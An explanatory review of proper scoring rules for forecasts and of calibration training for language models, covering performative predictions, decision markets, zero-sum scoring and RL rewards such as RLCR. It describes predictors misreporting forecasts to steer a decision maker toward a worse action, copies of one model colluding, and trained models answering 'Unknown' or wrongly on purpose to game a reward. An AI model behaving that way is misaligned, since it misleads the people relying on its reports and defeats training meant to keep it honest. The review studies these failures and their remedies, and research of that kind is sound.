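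*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasting the outcome under each policy can work even when no single forecast can be right. Suppose many people will be infected without distancing and few with it, and a government imposes distancing whenever a forecaster gives many infections a probability above 50%. No single forecast can be right, because a probability above 50% leads to few infections and a lower one leads to many. But "many without distancing, few with it" is correct whichever policy the government chooses. This works because the forecast affects infections only through the policy. If it also frightened people into staying at home, the probabilities for each policy would still depend on the forecast.

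Forecasts for each action cannot all be scored, because nobody observes what would have happened under the actions not taken. A decision market has the same problem. Traders bet on the outcome under each action, and the organiser cancels the bets on every action except the one it takes.

Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), as do Boeken and colleagues. A decision maker wants a project to succeed and will take whichever action has the higher predicted chance of success. The true chances are 50% for action 1 and 25% for action 2.

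| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | 2 | 0.81 |

The predictor gets a higher expected score by persuading the decision maker not to take the better action, because a 25% chance is easier to predict than a 50% chance. Its forecast for action 2 is accurate, and its false forecast for the better action goes untested because the decision maker doesn't take that action.

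Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this for a single predictor if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be used without knowing which ones the decision maker prefers. A symmetric, strictly proper rule fails in the example because its curve G for a yes/no question is lowest at 50%, so an honest forecast for action 2 always earns more than an honest forecast for action 1.

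Boeken and colleagues prove a broader negative result that covers any case where the forecast can affect which action is chosen. If the decision maker tends to choose the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are accurate, the predictor may have a reason to misreport even its forecast for the action taken.

### Random choices and other remedies for one predictor

If a decision maker gives each action some chance of being chosen, every forecast has some chance of being scored. In a 2011 method by Chen, Kash and colleagues, which Hudson describes, the decision maker draws the action at random and divides the predictor's score by the probability of that action. Each forecast then earns its ordinary score on average, whatever probabilities the decision maker sets, as it does when an organiser scores a random sample of predictions.

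In the example, honest forecasts earn an expected 0.75 + 0.8125 = 1.5625. Reporting 20% for action 1 may make the decision maker choose action 2 more often, but it lowers the expected score for action 1 from 0.75 to 0.66, so the predictor's expected total falls by 0.09.

This remedy requires the decision maker to sometimes take bad actions. A company could accept this when choosing between two web page designs, but a hospital could not randomly withhold a treatment that it believed would save a patient. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

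The decision maker can instead give up symmetry and reward the predictor for good outcomes. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the predictor gets the highest expected reward by steering the decision maker to action 1. But it has no reason to report 50% for that action rather than 60%. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small multiple of a strictly proper score to the reward. With a fifth of the quadratic score added, honest forecasts get 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while steering the decision maker to action 2 gets about 0.41. The multiple must be smaller than the gap in value between any two actions, so that easier predictions can never make up for a worse action.

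Paying for outcomes requires the organiser to put a value on every possible outcome, which is difficult for complex decisions. Hudson warns that it can also fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report them.

Boeken and colleagues propose another method for an organiser who observes several independent outcomes after the same forecast. It estimates the forecast's error and removes the part of the score that depends on how predictable the event was. For a yes/no event, if the forecast is q and a share s of n outcomes are yes, the estimated squared error is

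(q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals (q − f(q))², so a self-consistent report has the lowest expected error. The method solves the opening example with as few as two outcomes, although the estimate would be very noisy. When there are forecasts for several actions, the method removes the reward for steering, but the forecaster can still steer because a false forecast for an action not taken is not penalized.

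### Two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and score each relative to the others. After the decision maker acts and the outcome is known, each predictor receives its own proper score minus the average score of its rivals, as in the zero-sum Peer score. An action that makes the outcome easier to predict helps all the predictors equally, so the gain cancels out.

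The decision maker also needs a rule for combining forecasts that disagree. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action whose forecast is best. The table shows how this exposes false reports in the earlier example, where two predictors, A and B, both know the true chances of 50% and 25%.

| A's forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | B's forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | A's expected score minus B's |
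|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 50%, 25% (honest) | 1 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% (honest) | 1 | −0.09 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 20%, 25% | 1 | +0.09 |
| 50%, 80% | 50%, 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 50%, 80% | 2 | +0.30 |

In the third row, both predictors hide the better action and the decision maker chooses the worse one. This isn't an equilibrium, because A can gain 0.09 by telling the truth, as the fourth row shows. In the fifth row, both exaggerate the worse action. A can again gain by being honest, because B's forecast of 80% still leads the decision maker to take action 2, and B's inaccurate forecast is then tested against the outcome.

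Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and all the predictors are honest about that action. The result holds for any number of actions and outcomes. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this kind can achieve it, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

Predictors have less incentive to be honest about actions the decision maker doesn't take. In equilibrium, a small false report about such an action doesn't lower a predictor's expected score. A large one is risky, because a rival can persuade the decision maker to take the action by making it look attractive, then gain from the error. Under the log score, a predictor that gives a possible outcome 0% risks an infinite loss this way. If the decision maker chooses at random among several good actions, predictors do strictly better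 by being honest about each of them, and the decision maker never has to risk a terrible one.

With two predictors, the decision maker can average their forecasts instead of using the more favourable one, provided it judges actions by expected value or in a similarly consistent way. With three or more, one honest predictor may not be able to move the average enough to correct the others. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that averaging still works if the predictors can form groups that change their reports together. It also works if the decision maker occasionally leaves one predictor out of the average at random.

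The list of actions has to be detailed enough to leave the predictor little room for influence. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the predictor could still steer the diner towards a particular dish. A long list can still be practical, because the decision maker can split it in half, ask which half would lead to the better result and repeat with that half. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons.

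### What the toy experiments found

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker was more likely to take an action if the forecasts gave that action a higher expected value. The training was designed to reward the predictor for any score improvement that came from changing the decision.

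Without zero-sum scoring, the predictor became very accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply. The decision maker's results also stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed this behaviour faster and more fully than training that simply stopped rewarding it. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate prediction can then score higher if its action is chosen.

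These experiments show that the method can work when training pushes hard towards steering, but not whether a large language model would learn to steer in ordinary training, or whether zero-sum scoring would stop it. The two predictions also came from the same network, with small random differences, so neither had a lasting advantage over the other.

### Collusion and unequal information

Two predictors cannot both gain points by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero, but they do not lose any either. In the third row of the table, both hide the better action and each still expects a score of zero, the same as if both were honest. Even a small benefit from action 2 therefore makes the false reports worthwhile, whether the predictors themselves prefer that action or one owner controls both and profits from it.

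One dishonest predictor may be enough to steer the choice of action. If B is honest, A can still get action 2 chosen by reporting 51% for it, which lowers A's expected score by 0.07 points. The scoring rule penalizes steering, but a larger reward from outside the game would outweigh that penalty.

Unequal information is a more basic problem, because predictors who care only about their scores can still gain by steering the choice of action. Suppose the true chances of success are 60% for action 1 and 10% for action 2. A knows this, while B has poor information and reports 50% and 55%.

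| A's forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | A's expected score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% (honest) | 1 | 0.01 |
| 40%, 10% | 2 | 0.20 |

A does best by hiding the good action, because B's forecast for the bad one is further from the truth. The decision maker then has a 10% chance of success instead of 60%. A careful B would lower its forecast for action 2, though it can't know by how much, because the decision maker is likely to take that action because of B's forecast only if A rates it lower.

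Hudson's theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves open the case where predictors have different information. Hudson considers this problem less serious when both predictors come from the same model, and the experiments with slightly different predictions support this for small, random gaps in knowledge. Two systems from different developers, with different search tools, could have much larger and more predictable gaps in knowledge.

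Using copies of one model makes the competitors' information more equal but raises the collusion problem in another form. Each copy may predict that the other's report will match its own. Its expected score would then be zero for every possible report, so the competition would give it no incentive to be honest.

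## Do scoring rules make language models calibrated in practice?

Training a small language model with a proper scoring rule usually makes it much better calibrated on the kind of question used in training. The gain shrinks on new subjects, and a badly chosen reward can train the model to give wrong answers when it could give correct ones. There is much weaker evidence that describing a point scheme in the prompt improves calibration.

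### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a program gives each answer a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Developers usually train models to reason with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds a proper score to the reward. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and states a confidence q that the answer is right. The reward is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence, which gives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

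A weather forecaster cannot choose the weather, but this model chooses the answer whose chances it then estimates. The reward must therefore make honesty the best strategy for any given answer, and also pay more for answers that are more likely to be right. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The best report is q = p, which gives an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model scores best on average by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real confidence.

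Other combinations fail this test. With a log penalty instead of the squared one, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected score of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). An answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, which is lower than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | Squared penalty, no point for a right answer | One point, squared penalty (RLCR) | One point, doubled squared penalty | One point, log penalty |
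|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The convex curve G from the second section explains the pattern. If a right answer is worth λ points, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected score of λp + G(p). This score rises with p only if the slope of G never drops below −λ. For the quadratic score, the slope is 2p − 1, which is never below −1, so one point is exactly enough. For the log score, the slope falls without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite number of points is enough.

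Clipping makes the log score usable. If the program treats any confidence below 0.5% as 0.5%, the steepest slope is −5.3, so a right answer must be worth at least 5.3 points. If a right answer were worth one point, the program would have to clip at 27%.

A model that forecasts a fixed yes/no event cannot swap the question for an easier one, so a proper score is enough on its own. Either the quadratic or the log score works.

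### What RLCR achieved

To evaluate their RLCR method, MIT researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They then tested it on questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. Calibration error here is the ECE described earlier, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

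| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. In a second experiment with 15,000 maths problems, the calibration error on maths was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same. The method also worked on two other models, though less well on Qwen3-8B, where the calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

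Most of the HotpotQA gain came from removing overconfidence rather than from telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR had an average quadratic score of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. A model with RLCR's accuracy that gave 62% confidence to every answer would score about 0.765. RLCR's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

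### Models that learn to answer wrongly

The MIT researchers took a model that already answered well and trained it on the squared penalty alone. As predicted, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and its calibration error was also zero.

The log penalty gave mixed results. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. Under the log penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, while the RLCR model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. But on HotpotQA the log version reached 59.5% accuracy, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* found no sign of deliberate wrong answers.

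A later study, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did find them on real questions. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with different rewards. The table shows accuracy on the easiest questions from a maths dataset, and on the easiest and hardest from a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

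| Reward | Maths, easiest | HotpotQA, easiest | HotpotQA, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| One point, squared penalty (RLCR) | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| One point, doubled squared penalty | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| One point, log penalty | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| One point, log penalty divided by 5.3 | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

The doubled penalty and the full log penalty both reward the model for giving up on hard questions, and it gave up on most of them. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the effect depends on the data. On a second maths dataset, the log penalty lowered accuracy on the hardest questions only from 32.3% to 27.5%, and on HotpotQA with nothing removed, it made almost no difference.

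RLCR's own reward still worked in the new tests, so this isn't a failed replication. But the new results do weaken the earlier reassuring finding about the log penalty. The MIT test used a larger model and only questions that came with all the necessary paragraphs, where giving up brings little benefit.

A reward that is sound in theory can still give poor results in training. Tan and colleagues tested another reward that meets their conditions for discouraging deliberate errors but penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Training with it gave an accuracy of 33.1% on the easiest maths questions, about 20 percentage points lower than training with the right-or-wrong reward.

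*RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR. It keeps the reward for the answer and also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning.

### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to train only the model's stated confidence, not its answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had the model answer first and treated that answer as fixed. It then rewarded the model's confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, using a clipped log score. Because the model could not gain by changing its answer, the log score gave it no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, even without a bonus for correct answers.

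They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the untrained model for its confidence | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.59 |
| Ask repeatedly and measure agreement | 62.2% | 0.113 | 0.82 |
| Train a separate probe on the model's internal state | 59.3% | 0.019 | 0.82 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.86 |

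The probe had a slightly lower calibration error, but the trained model was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and it needs no second system or repeated sampling. On the same questions, the method reduced calibration error from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen-2.5-3B, so the smaller model's confidence was still off by about 15 percentage points on average.

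Keeping the answers fixed prevents any improvement in accuracy and may also make calibration harder to learn. When the MIT researchers applied a similar restriction to their HotpotQA model, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other, or that a model already trained on right-or-wrong rewards is a poor starting point.

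### Training on real events

Trivia answers are already known, so a well-informed model could in principle be certain of all of them. Forecasting questions test whether the same rewards work when nobody knows the answer yet.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, reported a probability, and received the negative squared error as its reward. The first training set had 10,000 questions, and a later one added roughly 100,000 written by software. The test used 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. In the table, ReMax and modified GRPO are two training algorithms, and the ReMax entry combines seven forecasts per question.

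| Forecaster | Average quadratic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.785 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.810 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.808 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.798 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.849 | 0.043 |

The trained model significantly outscored both the untrained model it started from and o1, a much larger model then among the strongest available, but it scored much worse than the market price. The evidence for better calibration is weaker than the evidence for a better score, because the 95% interval for the ReMax model's calibration error runs from 0.041 to 0.082, almost up to the untrained model's 0.089.

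In a simulation of one-share bets against the market, the ReMax model earned $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. The simulation assumed a cost of one cent per share for fees and price movements. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, so the model seems to have had some information not reflected in the price. Several of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the extra questions.

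*Future-as-Label* (2026) used the log score as the reward instead. On 293 Metaculus questions and 500 synthetic ones, the log score, the quadratic score and calibration all improved during training. Prompting the untrained model repeatedly and taking the median helped less. The log reward did no visible harm, as expected from the argument about fixed yes/no questions.

Yes/no questions are less useful for training because a model with bad reasoning is often right by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They had language models write roughly 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, checked them, and trained Qwen3-8B on the 52,183 they kept. They then tested the model on events from May to August 2025. They report that it matched much larger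 commercial models in accuracy and calibration, and that the calibration gains carried over to benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

On open-ended questions, the model again chooses its own answer, so the reward needs a bonus for being right. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, while the RLCR reward alone discouraged the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions. Their final reward combines the two. The p² formula suggests why exploration suffered under RLCR alone, since replacing an answer that has a 1% chance of being right with one that has a 5% chance raises the expected reward by only 0.0024. With a second point for a right answer, the expected reward is p + p², and the same improvement raises it by 0.0424.

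### How normalisation undoes a proper score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average preserves the incentive to be honest, as it does in the Peer score, but dividing by the standard deviation can remove it.

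Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the group has two forecasts, 80% and 100%. With two responses, the division always turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower one into −1.

| Lead of the 100% forecast over the 80% one | If yes | If no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | +0.04 | −0.36 | −0.04 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +2 | −2 | +1.2 |

The honest forecast has the better average score, but the algorithm reinforces the exaggerated one because it rewards whichever forecast came closer, regardless of the margin. The standard deviation is nine times as large after a no as after a yes, so dividing by it gives the two outcomes different weights. With those weights fixed, the formula from the section on points gives a best report of 97%. Larger groups reduce the effect, but the divisor still depends on the outcome.

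Turtel and colleagues saw this drift in practice. With the standard algorithm, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0% or 100%. In one case the model wrote that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and then gave a forecast of zero. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%. RLCR also leaves out the division, as do Chandak and colleagues and Tan and colleagues in their experiments.

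Removing it, however, caused some of the forecasting model's responses to switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign text, nonsense and missing explanations, which made these failures less common but didn't eliminate them. The scoring rule can remain proper with such penalties, provided they don't depend on the probability the model reports.

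### Few outcomes, and outcomes that leak

Each resolved event gives a training algorithm very little information. Suppose a model reports 75% on many independent events that each have a 70% chance. Reporting 70% would improve its expected quadratic score by 0.0025 per question, but the difference between the two reports' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The expected improvement reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,300 questions. A few thousand outcomes can therefore correct gross overconfidence, but finer adjustments need far more.

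Turtel and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same questions led to severe overfitting because the model learned the outcomes themselves, so they showed it each question once, in date order. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also used a single training pass, with eight forecasts on each of about 2,100 Polymarket questions, all about events after the model's release. It used the quadratic score partly because a bounded reward makes training less noisy.

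Leaked answers do more harm in training than in a test because the model learns to use shortcuts. When Chandak and colleagues left in the training set questions that gave away their own answers, the model became worse at forecasting. They avoided live search engines and instead gave the model articles from a fixed archive, dated at least a month before each question resolved.

Training on events that have not yet resolved avoids leaks from the future altogether. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model this way for eight consecutive days, updating it as outcomes arrived, and reports better forecasts on a common set of 500 questions. Eight days can cover only events that resolve quickly, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer-range forecasts.

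Errors in grading also affect what the model learns. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the real outcome, and manual checks found it was at least 95% accurate. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, a model gets its best expected score by stating 95% for an answer that is certain to be right. The scoring rule then calibrates the model to the chance that the grader accepts an answer rather than the chance that the answer is right.

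### Poor transfer to new subjects

A proper score rewards calibration only on the training questions. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on the other datasets. The latter was half the untrained model's error, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points. When the MIT researchers sampled several answers to one question from these datasets, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

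Training with Rewarding Doubt also transferred unevenly to other kinds of questions. After the model was trained on trivia, its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but rose from 0.28 to 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

A single dataset can also make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards states a confidence of 85% to 100% on nearly every question. It looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it happens to get about 90% of questions right, but badly calibrated on almost every other dataset.

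Some of the damage from narrow training is superficial. One RLCR model, trained first on worked examples and then on maths, answered only 43.8% of questions on other subjects correctly. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

### Telling a model about points

A training reward changes a model's parameters whether or not the model has any information about the reward. Winning points promised in a prompt doesn't change the parameters, so the promise works only if the model follows it as an instruction. In the earlier test of stated penalties, the four leading models only partly followed such instructions.

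The RLCR experiments allow a rough comparison between instructions and training, though the instructions did not mention points. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which fell to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, December 2025), a pilot study, tested points directly. Six language models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three others predicted which answers were right. Each of the three went through the questions in four rounds of 25, with results after every round. In the control condition, they only predicted right or wrong. In the betting condition, they started with a million units of an imaginary currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning or losing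 the stake.

| | Control | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy in round 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy in round 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |

The overall difference was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .089). Each condition had 5,400 predictions but only nine runs, three per model, and runs of the same model were often nearly identical. The improvement from the first round to the last was significantly larger with betting (p = .011), but the betting runs also started four points lower.

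The pilot doesn't show whether the points caused either difference, because the prompts differed in other ways. The control prompt addressed the model as "a careful forecaster" and the betting prompt as "an expert gambler and forecaster", and only the betting runs included stakes and a running balance. Much of the improvement may also have come from the predictors discovering an easy solution to the task. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time and the other two at most 38%, so predicting success for the four and failure for the two would have been correct 86% of the time.

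Todasco considers the stakes more interesting than the accuracy. Predictions were right 74% of the time when the stake was 1,000 or less, and 168 of 170 were right when it was 40,000 or more. Timing may explain part of this pattern. The models were more accurate in the last round, and they could also bet more then because their average balance had more than quadrupled by the start of it.

Betting at even odds is not a proper scoring rule. A player that wants the most coins on average should bet the maximum on its surest predictions until the coins run out, and the minimum on the rest. A stake of 40,000 therefore does not correspond to any particular probability, and the pilot did not measure calibration. Todasco proposes a larger, automated study that replaces the bets with probabilities and a proper scoring rule.
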